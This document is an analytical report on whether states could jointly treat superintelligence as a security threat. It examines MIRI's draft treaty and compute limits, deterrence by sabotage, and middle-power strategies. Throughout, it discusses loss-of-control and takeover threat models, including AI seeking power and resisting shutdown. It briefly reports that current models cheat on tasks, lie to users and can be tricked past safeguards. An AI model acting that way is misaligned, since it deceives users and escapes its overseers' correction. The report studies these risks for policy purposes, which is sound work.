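# Could a coalition of states treat superintelligence as a national security threat and act against it?

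## What it means to call superintelligence a security threat

Superintelligence, or artificial superintelligence (ASI), is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental tasks. Several of the world's most powerful companies are trying to build it. Some researchers and campaigners argue that the attempt endangers every state, including the one that builds it, so rival states have reason to unite against it as they have against common enemies in war. Others take the technology just as seriously but conclude that a state is safest if it builds superintelligence first or can sabotage anyone else who tries. Much of the dispute depends on when rivals stop treating each other as the main danger, which is an old question in international politics.

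Writers usually distinguish superintelligence from artificial general intelligence (AGI). *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) defines AGI as AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. Superintelligence would be far more capable, perhaps as far ahead of people as people are of frogs or fieldmice. *The Problem* (2024), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group that wants development halted, adds that such a system would surpass humans in economic, scientific and military ability, which would interest a defence ministry. Since September 2026, US officials have also used "super intelligence" more loosely, to mean AI in general. So when The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI* reported in October that the Trump administration was setting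 up its first system for policing "superintelligence" developers, the word did not imply that anyone had built superintelligence in the stricter sense.

It is unclear how close superintelligence is. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said on a podcast released on 6 December 2026 that humanity is "on the eve of the singularity", a hypothetical point at which AI advances too fast for people to understand or control. *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (Sanders, 2026) reports that he also said his confidence that full recursive self-improvement (AI improving AI without human input) would go well for people was "not super-high", and that the world would need limits on how fast and how far it goes. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a week earlier Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman had called on AI labs to agree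 on such limits, with safeguards before each step up. A chief executive has reasons to exaggerate what his product can do, but fewer to say it is hard to control. Estimates vary more outside the companies. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts who gave even odds that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. Many forecasters have since shortened their estimates to within a decade, while sceptics answer that even brilliant ideas must still go through procurement and production.

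### Three dangers, three enemies

A government might fear superintelligence for three separate reasons, and a good deal of confusion about coalitions comes from sliding between them.

One threat is loss of control, in which people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system that acts against their interests. Rendall and colleagues explain how this could happen even if the system has no malice. Developers train AI by rewarding the behaviour they want, but this mostly doesn't show them why a system behaves as it does. Many different goals can produce the same good behaviour in training but lead to different behaviour once the system is in use. Almost any goal is also easier to reach if the system has more power and resources and nobody can switch it off. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) add two other routes. Armies and companies might hand over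 one decision after another to AI until they cannot take them back, or a single person might deliberately release a capable system with no safeguards.

Opinions differ widely on how likely superintelligence is to cause a catastrophe. MIRI expects human extinction if anyone builds it with something like today's methods. Rose Hadshar, in a 2023 review quoted by Rendall and colleagues, found it hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none. The harm would fall on everyone, which is what matters for coalitions. The state that built the system would have no more protection than its enemies.

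A different fear is that a rival will gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that it could impose its will on all other states. The speed of AI-driven research makes such a lead conceivable. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class AI research at 100 times human pace. Even if the copies together sped research up only tenfold, they would fit a decade of progress into a year. *Modeling the Geopolitics of AI Development* argues that once AI does most of the work of improving AI, whoever has the best system also improves fastest, so the gap can only widen.

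Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two levels of advantage that superintelligence could give the leading state. "Subnuclear dominance" would let it subdue its adversaries while their nuclear deterrents still worked, for instance with a cyberweapon that wrecks a country's critical infrastructure all at once. A "strategic monopoly" would also neutralize those deterrents, perhaps through sensors that reveal every submarine or an impenetrable missile shield. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, argues that countermeasures could thwart such schemes and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. Other analysts expect espionage to make any lead short-lived. But a state can go to war over a lead that would never have been decisive. If the advantage is real and the builder keeps control of its superintelligence, the advantage harms everyone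 else.

Misuse by third parties is the most familiar of the three. In 1995 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, with limited expertise, released sarin in the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring more than 5,000. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a similar group could cause far more harm if AI guided it step by step through designing and spreading a pathogen. This danger could arise before superintelligence, and states have long experience keeping dangerous materials from terrorists.

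States would need different partners depending on which danger they fear, because each danger has a different source. If states fear losing control of a superintelligence, the threat is any project that might produce one, including their own, and a coalition fails unless it binds the states capable of such a project. If states fear a rival's advantage, the threat is whoever leads. The others might ally against the leader, or the leader's friends might support it to keep a worse rival from catching up. If states fear misuse, the natural coalition is a group that keeps its own advanced AI and denies it to outsiders. The United States and China could both join that group and keep racing each other.

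Rendall and colleagues divide the dangers differently, into being overtaken, war, and loss of control. A race could lead to war, but that war would result from how states react to a rival's lead, and it would not give a coalition another enemy to fight.

A state watching a rival try to build superintelligence has reason to stop the project whether it fails or succeeds. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that losing control of the system would endanger all states, while success would threaten the survival of the builder's peers. The state running the project has conflicting motives, because the risk of losing control is a reason to halt and the hope of a lead is a reason to hurry. Hendrycks and colleagues recall the Cold War phrase "Better dead than Red" and worry that officials might accept a double-digit chance of losing control if the alternative were falling behind. By contrast, the physicist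 Arthur Compton set three in a million as the highest acceptable chance that the first atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere. A leading state's willingness to join a coalition therefore depends heavily on how much weight its government gives to loss of control, because that is the only one of the two dangers it shares with its rivals while it is ahead.

### What the security label changes

While AI remains a matter of technology policy, legislatures, regulators and companies debate it more or less openly and weigh safety against growth. Much AI regulation can be made this way. In *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) cite the Biden administration's 2023 order requiring developers of models above a certain threshold to report on their training and test results, and note that drug makers and the aviation industry follow similar rules. They doubt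 that ordinary politics could produce a scheme in which governments register, monitor and control every system above a given capability, and think this would probably require treating AI as a security problem first.

Once a government calls superintelligence a security threat, different people make the decisions about it. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells note that the US Department of Homeland Security, including its office for countering weapons of mass destruction, has already become more involved. It also becomes easier to justify secrecy and spending beyond what any science budget would allow. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, cost 0.4 per cent of US GDP. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on it to acquire AGI.

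Calling superintelligence a security threat also widens the range of measures states might take. The first are export controls, mainly on compute, the computing power used to train or run AI, which is measured in arithmetic operations (FLOP) or numbers of chips. Sanctions come next, and MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), lists them among the tools for bringing in reluctant states. More severe measures include covert sabotage and open attack on data centres. Governments have considered comparable steps before. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the United States seriously weighed crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, and that Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, once proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union. Nobody carried out either idea, but people in authority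 discuss bombing a foreign facility in response to a security threat, not a product safety problem.

Scholars use the term securitisation for this passage from ordinary to emergency politics, in which people come to accept an issue as a threat that justifies exceptional measures. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde gave the theory its standard form in 1998. It holds that the word "security" works more like a promise than a description, because saying it performs an act. Wæver wrote a few years earlier, in *Securitization and Desecuritization*, that an official who uses the word claims "a special right to use whatever means are necessary" against the danger. The claim succeeds only if an audience accepts it. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells stress that success shows only that the portrayal persuaded people, not that the threat is real. The theory therefore doesn't help decide whether superintelligence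 is dangerous. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026), which compares the United States, the European Union and China, also finds it of limited use in explaining how governments turn a declared threat into working institutions.

Calling superintelligence a security threat can justify a race as easily as a halt. E-International Relations' *Securitisation Theory* gives the questions to put to any such claim: "Security for whom? Security from what?" A government that wants to protect humanity from AI has a reason to restrain itself along with others, while one that wants to protect the nation from China has a reason to hurry. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells found both aims in the 25 American texts they analysed. The 2019 report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence referred to China 696 times. Militarisation made up 10.67 per cent of the themes they coded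 in that report and 1.60 per cent in Biden's order, while regulation made up 3.34 per cent in the report and 20.32 per cent in the order. Most of the scientists' statements in the sample described a danger to humanity as a whole.

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) reports that major AI developers also used national security language throughout their submissions on the US government's AI Action Plan. It argues that equating AI leadership with national security creates "a nearly irresistible argument against meaningful regulation". Wæver had identified the general problem long before, which is that those who run a state can easily use the security label for their own purposes.

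In his doctoral dissertation, the international relations scholar Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023) asked why states so often fail to act against threats to humankind, studying the attempt to control atomic energy in the 1940s, the Biological Weapons Convention and AI since 2014. He concluded that action depends on agreement among the great powers, and that agreement fails when "fear of 'the Other' outweighs fear of an existential threat". This is a serious objection to seeking a halt by alarming defence ministries. Self-interested fear can still serve the common interest, however, if states fear the weapon itself. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, who are less pessimistic about national motives, point out that states first gave up their biological weapons programmes out of national calculation and negotiated the convention afterwards.

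### Who might combine, and in what form

In this report, the major powers are the United States and China, where the leading AI developers are based. Middle powers, such as Canada, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands, have real economic, diplomatic or military weight but cannot compete alone at the AI frontier. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) notes that scholars of international relations have never agreed on what "middle power" means. Writers on AI use the term more narrowly. The division follows from the cost of building superintelligence. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) expect that only well-resourced states in control of AI labs, data centres and chip plants could build the first one. A few governments could therefore create a danger that nearly all governments would face.

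MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) proposes the wartime coalition as the right model for states that want to prevent superintelligence. A defensive coalition consists of states, often rivals, that join to defeat a common threat. They need to agree on little else, and the coalition lasts about as long as the threat does. Members of a mutual-defence alliance such as NATO instead promise to help one another if attacked, and hope the promise will deter attackers. MIRI thinks deterrence would fail here because some powerful actors want superintelligence too badly.

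A universal treaty, by contrast, is open to every state and sets common rules, usually with no end date. It relies heavily on verification, the means by which parties check each other's compliance. Nonproliferation treaties are the usual precedent for AI, but MIRI points out that they are meant to stop a weapon from spreading after someone has it, whereas its own plan would prevent anyone from building superintelligence. MIRI's plan is a hybrid because it has the legal form of a treaty, yet MIRI believes that agreement between the United States and China would be enough to bring in the other potential developers or suppress their work.

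MIRI concedes that the military analogy is imperfect, since one could object that the threat is not clear, not external and perhaps not something a coalition can defeat. The objection that it is not external looks the most awkward. Britain and the Soviet Union allied against a foreign army in 1941, whereas the two states that would have to lead this coalition are home to the projects it would exist to stop.

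Four positions follow from these disagreements. MIRI wants the United States and China to lead a halt that lasts until people know how to build superintelligence safely. The campaign group ControlAI and the AI company Conjecture want middle powers to unite first and put pressure on those two countries. Leicht, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, praises this plan for its honesty but does not expect it to work. Hendrycks and colleagues rely on deterrence without a coalition, in which each state threatens to sabotage any rival's bid for dominance. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. The fourth camp sees security as staying ahead, as the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner urged the United States to do in 2024, or, for countries that cannot lead, as securing access to the leader's AI, a course the research group Forethought has mapped out for middle powers.

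## The case for a defensive coalition led by the United States and China

The fullest case for a halt led by the two major powers comes from MIRI's Technical Governance Team. *The Coalition* contains the political argument, and the team's draft agreement, fifteen articles long, contains the rules. Both appeared in November 2025. The team does not lay out its argument as a list of premises, but the steps are these:

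1. If anyone builds superintelligence with present methods, it will probably kill everyone.
2. The danger does not depend on who builds it.
3. No state can remove the danger alone, because a halt in one country leaves the others free to continue.
4. States facing destruction have set rivalry aside before, as Britain and the Soviet Union did in 1941.
5. The United States and China, which lead the world in AI, therefore have reason to combine.

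The claim that no state can act alone has the most concrete support. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* estimates that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. It also estimates that if both countries paused but didn't enforce a pause elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

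The case depends mostly on the claim that superintelligence would cause human extinction. MIRI argues that AI will not stop at human level, and points to AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go from scratch and could outplay every human within three days. It also thinks a superintelligence would very likely pursue goals, and very likely the wrong ones. As part of its evidence, MIRI notes that users can still trick today's models into producing what their developers tried to block, and that the models sometimes cheat on tasks or lie to users despite their developers' best efforts. It reasons that a field which cannot solve these easier problems will not solve the harder ones in time. That is a fair inference about how well developers control their products, but it does not show that a more capable system would kill everyone. Go is also a poor guide to how fast a machine could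 master the rest of the world, because the game has fixed rules and a clear winner.

Many experts who take the danger seriously put it much lower than MIRI does. The team cites Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, who spoke in 2023 of a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe, and Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, who has given a range of 10 to 25 per cent. In a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, 38 per cent saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. The team argues that a 10 per cent chance is enough to justify action. Nuclear regulators and others already impose strict rules to prevent disasters that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people.

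This is a strong argument for caution, but a weaker one for the coalition than the team supposes. Suppose a government puts the chance of losing control at 10 per cent. In the other 90 per cent of cases, someone ends up with a superintelligence that obeys orders, and a leading state would be tempted to hurry in the hope of controlling it. Churchill faced no such temptation in 1941, since there was no chance that a German victory would leave Britain ruling the world. The wartime comparison fits better the closer a government's estimate is to MIRI's. To join the coalition, a government at 10 per cent would also need to believe that its rival will stop.

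### Why MIRI rejects deterrence and nonproliferation

*The Coalition* describes a world MIRI finds plausible, in which either the US or the Chinese government is fairly confident that superintelligence would kill everyone, and the other has enough doubt to hesitate. Other states and large technology companies hold views ranging from support for a halt to open hostility. Some of the hostile ones expect superintelligence to bring them unlimited wealth and power. MIRI thinks that nobody can deter them, and that the coalition therefore has to make it impossible for anyone to build superintelligence by unsafe methods. A footnote qualifies this slightly by saying it may be enough that worried governments fear such people exist.

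David Abecassis, a member of the team, explains the reasoning in more detail in *Refining MAIM*, MIRI's essay on Hendrycks and colleagues' plan for deterrence by sabotage. A threat deters when the expected punishment outweighs the expected gain. A leader who thinks superintelligence would bring permanent security, and who expects sabotage only to delay it, may decide that pursuing it is worth the risk. AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, which defends deterrence, is more optimistic about officials. It argues that national security establishments will understand the stakes, and that even a country's allies would be gravely concerned if it let AI systems design their successors with little human oversight.

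MIRI's claim seems stronger for a reckless company or faction than for a government, which has cities and an economy to lose. MIRI also still relies partly on deterrence. Abecassis's own remedy is to set the red line much earlier, when a country makes advanced chips or gathers them into large data centres, because outsiders can see both activities. The draft agreement follows the same logic by removing the means of building superintelligence and using threats to deter anyone from trying to get them back.

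MIRI objects to nonproliferation because it lets those who already have a dangerous technology keep developing it. Hendrycks and colleagues, for example, would secure AI chips and the most capable models against terrorists and rogue states, but their nonproliferation measures do not require the leading countries to stop improving their own systems. MIRI thinks this arrangement cannot last long. It agrees with Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, that keeping dangerous AI from spreading is very difficult while the most advanced systems keep improving. It therefore proposes to halt work on more advanced systems. This would also make cheating harder, because a secret project would have to hide years of research as well as the final training run.

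The two approaches still have a lot in common. MIRI's *Summary* (2026), a short guide to the draft, likens the agreement to the nuclear nonproliferation treaties and notes that the agreement's first article follows that of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Both approaches include export controls and inspections. The main difference is that the Non-Proliferation Treaty let the existing nuclear powers keep their weapons, while MIRI asks the most advanced countries to give up the most. MIRI admits that its plan would cede America's technological lead. China, being behind, would give up less, so its government may accept the agreement more readily than the US government would.

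### Who would join, and who would decide

MIRI released an earlier version of the draft alongside the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to MIRI's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, members of both houses of Congress had been asking what legislation would help. The version in the 2026 conference proceedings keeps the limits the team proposed in November 2025.

The proposed coalition begins as an agreement between the United States and China, which form an Executive Council that decides by unanimous consent. Other states join the coalition afterwards. A Coalition Technical Body tracks chips and reviews training runs day to day. Its director can change the main limits in an emergency, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it. The council might later admit other states with particular power over AI development, but the proposal is to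 keep it small so that it can act quickly.

The team counts on security guarantees and access to AI hardware to draw in nearly all other countries, which would have little say. They could suggest amendments and attend a review conference every three years, but the United States and China would keep a veto over all important decisions. This arrangement is probably realistic about power, but countries such as Germany or Japan would have to accept permanent limits controlled by two other governments.

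The council must also agree unanimously to challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to a suspected site, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory. The draft partly compensates by having each country run its own intelligence effort and letting members act on credible evidence of a violation without the council's approval. In a serious dispute between the two, the agreement would depend on what each could find out and do on its own.

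### The limits on computing power

The draft limits the computing power used to train AI systems, which developers can estimate before they start and inspectors can check by monitoring the chips. The team would prefer to limit what the systems can do, but nobody can measure that until a system exists, and by then it may be too late.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No report or approval |
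| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Report beforehand, approval from American and Chinese inspectors, monitoring throughout |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |

The developer of a training run in the middle band would hand over its code and give inspectors supervised access to its data. Inspectors from both countries would have to approve the run before training began, and the technical body could pause it if it found the results alarming. The body could also make exceptions for uses such as medical technology, self-driving vehicles and safety testing.

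A second limit, on hardware, would require any group of chips with more computing power than sixteen H100s to be kept in a registered, monitored facility. The H100 is an AI chip made by the American company Nvidia, and sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. MIRI compares a group of that size to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory. The hardware limit would help enforce the first limit, because sixteen H100s would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴.

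A university laboratory that uses eight H100s for five days to train a model to read X-rays needs nobody's permission. Under good conditions an H100 performs about 10¹⁵ training operations a second, so the run uses roughly 3.5 × 10²¹ FLOP (8 chips × 10¹⁵ operations × 432,000 seconds). That is about a third of the level at which monitoring starts, and the laboratory has too few chips to have to register.

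A company that wanted to train a general-purpose chatbot on 1,000 H100s in a registered data centre for thirty days would, by the same calculation, use 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is more than twice the ceiling, so the company could not lawfully begin. If it planned to stop after ten days, at about 8.6 × 10²³ FLOP, it could apply for approval.

These limits are far below the computing power leading developers already use for training. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* estimates that a training run at the ceiling would cost around a million dollars. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and would have been illegal. By 2025 developers had trained about thirty models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, ten times the ceiling. People could keep using all of these models, because the ban applies to new training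 and MIRI did not consider the models of the time dangerous in the relevant sense.

MIRI sets the ceiling so low because, it says, nobody knows how much computing power it takes to train a superintelligence. It calls its own figure a gamble, and compares the situation to driving in fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the sensible thing is to brake hard. It also expects the same amount of computing power to produce more capable models each year. By one estimate, better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given level of ability to a third every year, and MIRI thinks the recent pace is faster. If the agreement took two years to come into force, a ceiling that seemed severe at drafting could be fairly generous by then. At the estimated rate, a training run at the ceiling could match one that used 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP two years earlier, about twice what DeepSeek-R1 used.

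### The limits on research

This is also why the draft restricts research. If algorithms kept improving at that pace, the size of cluster that needed monitoring would shrink just as fast, from sixteen H100s to about five after one year, fewer than two after two years, and a fifth of a single chip after four. An ordinary home computer could provide that much computing power. The team doubts that anyone could monitor home computers and thinks it would be wrong to try. Sudden advances would be worse than the steady trend. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing power needed by an estimated factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of progress in one step.

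MIRI's proposal would restrict research on methods that make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, on ways of spreading training across many small sites, and on better AI chips or ways of making them. The technical body would classify such work as controlled, which means the body reviews it, or prohibited, which means no member may carry it out, fund it or share it. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or industrial automation, would remain unrestricted. Each government would need an agency to enforce the rules at home. MIRI thinks this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the restricted research.

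The team calls restrictions on research "controversial and normally a bad idea" and defends them only as necessary. The arithmetic supports that defense, since a limit on chips alone would gradually lose its effect within a few years. But the boundary between general research and applications will be hard to draw. A technique that helps a model learn from fewer medical scans may help any model learn from less data, and a committee would have to decide how to classify it. Companies and governments would have strong reasons to describe general research as an application.

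The draft is weakest against AI that already exists when the halt begins. Its main controls apply to training, on the assumption that existing models are not dangerous to use. The team acknowledges that a model able to automate much of AI research would break this assumption, because people could run it on permitted chips to find the algorithms the agreement forbids. Governments would then have to monitor what people use AI for, which is far more intrusive than monitoring how they train it. When the team explained its thresholds, it thought AI might carry out frontier research by itself within a couple of years. On that estimate, the plan as written might work for only that long.

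### Countries outside the agreement

Members would need the technical body's approval to sell AI chips, or the equipment to make them, to countries that stayed out, and the draft presumes that approval would be denied. A country would therefore have to join to run a large AI data centre.

If a country tried to build superintelligence anyway, members could restrict its trade, freeze its assets, refuse visas to its citizens or appeal to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, they could carry out cyber or military attacks on the facilities involved. MIRI would require members to try other means first except in emergencies, explain their actions publicly, keep harm to bystanders low and stop when the forbidden work stops. The Executive Council would review what they did. No member would have to take part in an attack, but each would have to help with reasonable measures or at least not obstruct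 them.

A country that never signed the treaty would not have agreed to its terms. MIRI answers that states attack what they see as threats to their survival with or without a treaty, so it is better to have rules and a way to settle disputes first. That argument holds for a government that has already decided to strike, but listing military action among the accepted remedies could make a hesitant government more willing to strike.

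### How the halt would begin and end

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* states that neither the United States nor China was worried enough in mid-2025 to accept a halt, so it outlines a gradual route. The two governments would first promise not to use AI for attacks such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and would start counting the chips in their own countries. Next they would open secure lines between senior officials and warn each other of major training runs. They would then negotiate limits and test ways of checking them. The early steps demand little of either government and would be useful even if the later ones never happened.

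The agreement has no end date. The team suggests several conditions for lifting the restrictions:

- Researchers have a record, over years, of solving problems in alignment, the work of making AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend.
- Experts broadly agree that the methods would work on a superintelligence.
- Governments have strong controls against misuse and against the spread of dangerous systems.
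- Any further development takes place in a cautious project under global monitoring.

Governments might add others, such as a plan for mass unemployment. The team thinks all this could take decades. It grants that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, but it would rather prepare for a long halt that turns out to be unnecessary than for a short one that ends too soon.

None of these conditions has a numerical threshold, and the two governments would have to agree that each had been met, so either could prolong the halt against the other's wishes. A government could withdraw on a year's notice, but it would have to spend that year cooperating as the others made sure it could no longer pursue superintelligence. That could mean dismantling its data centres, which neither the United States nor China seems likely to do.

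A long halt may also slow the alignment research that is supposed to end it. Some AI companies hope AI systems will do much of this research, but that would require better systems than the draft allows. The team replies that early systems may be too weak to solve the problem and that stronger ones may be too dangerous to trust with it. Both are possible, but someone who expects a stage when AI is strong enough to help and weak enough to control has good reason to prefer a slower, supervised race to a full halt.

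The team also responds to the objection that its plan would help authoritarian governments, since it involves monitoring researchers and concentrating AI hardware in fewer places. It argues that the present course is worse, because one to ten people at a private company could end up in control of a superintelligence, and that the American government already conducts extensive surveillance and inspects nuclear sites. The comparison with a private superintelligence is persuasive, but existing surveillance shows only that a state can acquire such powers, and one of the two governments that would run this system is already authoritarian.

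### MIRI's objections to its own analogy

*The Coalition* gives short replies to the three objections it raises against its own wartime comparison.

MIRI answers the objection that the threat is not clear by saying that it will become clearer with time, and hopes this will happen early enough. That may be right. An accident or a near miss could change minds quickly, and governments have often done things that seemed politically impossible a year before. But this answer is hard to reconcile with the draft agreement, where MIRI's team argues against waiting because nobody can reliably predict when AI will become dangerous. Governments might be convinced only when a system can automate AI research, and by then the draft's controls on training would no longer be enough. MIRI therefore needs governments to act while the evidence is still disputed, which wartime coalitions mostly did not have to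 do because the enemy's army was already advancing.

MIRI defends calling the threat external by saying that one can easily imagine "a country of geniuses in a data center" as a hostile foreign power. That describes a superintelligence that already exists and has turned on people. The coalition is meant to act earlier, when the system in the data centre still belongs to an American or Chinese company with investors, customers and friends in government. Accordingly, the first duty in the draft is to forbid superintelligence at home, and most of the articles concern a member's own chips, laboratories and researchers. The arrangement between Washington and Beijing would look much more like mutual disarmament than an alliance. The military comparison fits better when the two act together against someone else's project.

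MIRI says least about whether the threat can be defeated. It remarks that one can imagine the "resounding defeat" of such an adversary but does not explain how anyone would achieve it. If a superintelligence were as capable as MIRI believes, a coalition that had to fight one would presumably lose. The draft contains a better answer, which is to prevent a superintelligence from being built by controlling the chips. Nvidia designs most of these chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of those, and a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that TSMC relies on. This supply chain is narrow enough that a few governments could control it.

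Such a victory would never be final, though, because people would still know how to train AI. The coalition would therefore have to last until the problem of control was solved. By MIRI's dates, the alliances it uses as models lasted between two and ten years.

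## The case for middle powers acting first

MIRI's plan depends on the United States and China, the two countries that would give up the most. *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* (2025) proposes a plan that could start without either of them. Countries unable to build superintelligence themselves would sign a binding agreement to prevent it, then use their combined economic weight against any state that kept trying to build it. The pressure would grow until the United States and China joined as well.

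The paper comes from people who already wanted a ban. One of its authors, Andrea Miotti, founded and runs ControlAI, a non-profit that lobbies legislators in Britain, Canada, Germany and the United States. Another, Gabriel Alfour, was chief technology officer of the AI company Conjecture when the Center for AI Policy interviewed him for its podcast (*Gabe Alfour on Competing Beliefs About Superintelligence*, 2025). A third, Eva Behrens, previously worked on international AI policy at the Centre for Future Generations. The same group wrote *Modeling the Geopolitics of AI Development*, which explains why a middle power should want such an agreement. Miotti had co-written a 2024 plan for preventing superintelligence, so it makes sense to read the model as an argument for a policy the group already favoured.

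### What a race would bring

The model assumes that governments fail to agree on preventing dangerous AI, and that AI comes to do most of the work of improving AI. From then on, every capability that matters in a conflict would depend on how good each side's best AI is at AI research. The group thinks this makes such a future easier to forecast than most, because the many other factors that usually decide world politics would hardly count. The United States and China would put state money and security behind their projects, and each would try to gain a decisive strategic advantage first.

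Whether the trailing power attacks depends partly on how much it can see. If progress is predictable, or the leader cannot hide its programme, the trailing power will at some point realise that it has one last chance to act, and it may attack. If the leader hides its work well, the race continues until one side wins or loses control of its AI. This is a problem for anyone who wants a treaty, because inspectors need AI projects to be visible, but without a treaty that visibility could lead to war.

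| Outcome | What leads to it | What a middle power gets |
|---|---|---|
| One major power dominates | It builds superintelligence first and keeps control of it | Whatever the winner allows, with no means of resisting |
| War between the major powers | The trailing side attacks while it still can | The effects of a highly destructive war that it could not prevent |
| Loss of control | A system strong enough to dominate the world escapes its builders | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, along with everyone else |
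| AI progress stalls | AI never learns to automate AI research | Survival, but less bargaining power and some new dangers |

*Modeling the Geopolitics of AI Development* treats the last case briefly and offers no detailed forecast, since no single factor would decide events. Weaker AI might still undermine nuclear deterrence, put extreme power in a few hands as unemployment rose, or flood democracies with propaganda tailored to each reader. American and Chinese companies might also automate large parts of a middle power's economy, and that country would then lose much of its diplomatic leverage. A government could respond to most of these dangers with industrial policy, competition law or better defences, and they would not by themselves justify a ban on superintelligence.

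The forecast of total victory for one side depends on the claim that a lead can only grow. If the follower can steal or copy the leader's work, a lead may last only months, and the follower has less reason for a desperate attack. The danger of losing control doesn't depend on that claim, because two evenly matched projects could each build a system they can't control, and a close race would give both less time to be careful. A middle power that doubts the group's account of dominance can still share its fear of extinction.

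### What one country can do by itself

The group sees almost no chance that a middle power could win the race, and little chance that one could stop it alone. Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea come closest to being able to stop it, because the major powers need chips, machines or components from them. Any of the three could delay an AI programme by refusing to sell. But the group expects the major powers to build their own supply chains within a few years, so the delay would be temporary and the lost customers might never return. Taiwan would have another reason to hesitate, because it relies on American support against China.

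A nuclear-armed middle power such as Britain or France could threaten to use its weapons, but the group considers this "exceedingly shaky" as a deterrent for two reasons. First, nobody could say exactly which act would trigger a nuclear response, because a slight improvement in an AI system's research ability is harder to recognise than an army crossing a border. Second, the threat has no milder version. A government would be threatening to start a nuclear war over a research programme, and the other side would have good reason to doubt that it would do so.

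That leaves weaker states with an old strategy, allying with one of the strong ones and hoping it wins, which the group calls the Vassal's Wager. It works only if the patron builds superintelligence first, keeps control of it, avoids a devastating war with its rival, and then respects its ally's sovereignty even though the ally can no longer defend it.

A bet that depends on four conditions can be a poor one even when each condition looks likely. For illustration, a government might give its patron a 70 per cent chance of finishing first and, if it does, a 90 per cent chance of keeping control, a 90 per cent chance of avoiding war and an 80 per cent chance of leaving its allies free. The bet would then succeed about 45 per cent of the time (0.7 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8). The chances also affect one another, because a patron that cuts corners to finish first is probably more likely to lose control.

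The main alternative to the coalition is to bargain with the United States for access to its AI. The United Arab Emirates used its capital and energy to win access to advanced American models and a place in the American data-centre network. Chatham House, the British foreign policy institute, describes it as "a valued partner, not a vassal state". But this bargaining works because the United States wants Emirati money and electricity, and a country with superintelligence might need neither. Even now the United States can withdraw access quickly. *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Miotti, 2026) recounts how the Trump administration used export controls to bar foreigners from two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos, which forced the company to disable both.

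The group's main objection is that the wager does not reduce the risk of extinction. An alliance may improve how a country fares after its patron succeeds, but it doesn't reduce the chance of losing control of the AI, and could raise it if the country contributes money and chips that speed up the race. The group concludes that most middle powers have an interest in jointly preventing anyone, including their own allies, from developing superintelligence.

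This conclusion is more convincing for middle powers as a group than for any one of them. A country the size of Portugal would barely change the risk of extinction by joining the coalition, but it might immediately damage its relations with Washington. Each government therefore has reason to stay on good terms with the major powers and let the others confront them. Much of the proposed agreement is designed to overcome this temptation.

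### What members would give up

Members would first accept limits on themselves, with inspections to verify compliance. The group offers articles four to nine of MIRI's draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, as one suitable set of rules. These include limits on training runs, chip clusters and research. Under MIRI's draft, American and Chinese inspectors would approve training runs, so a coalition without those countries would need its own inspectorate.

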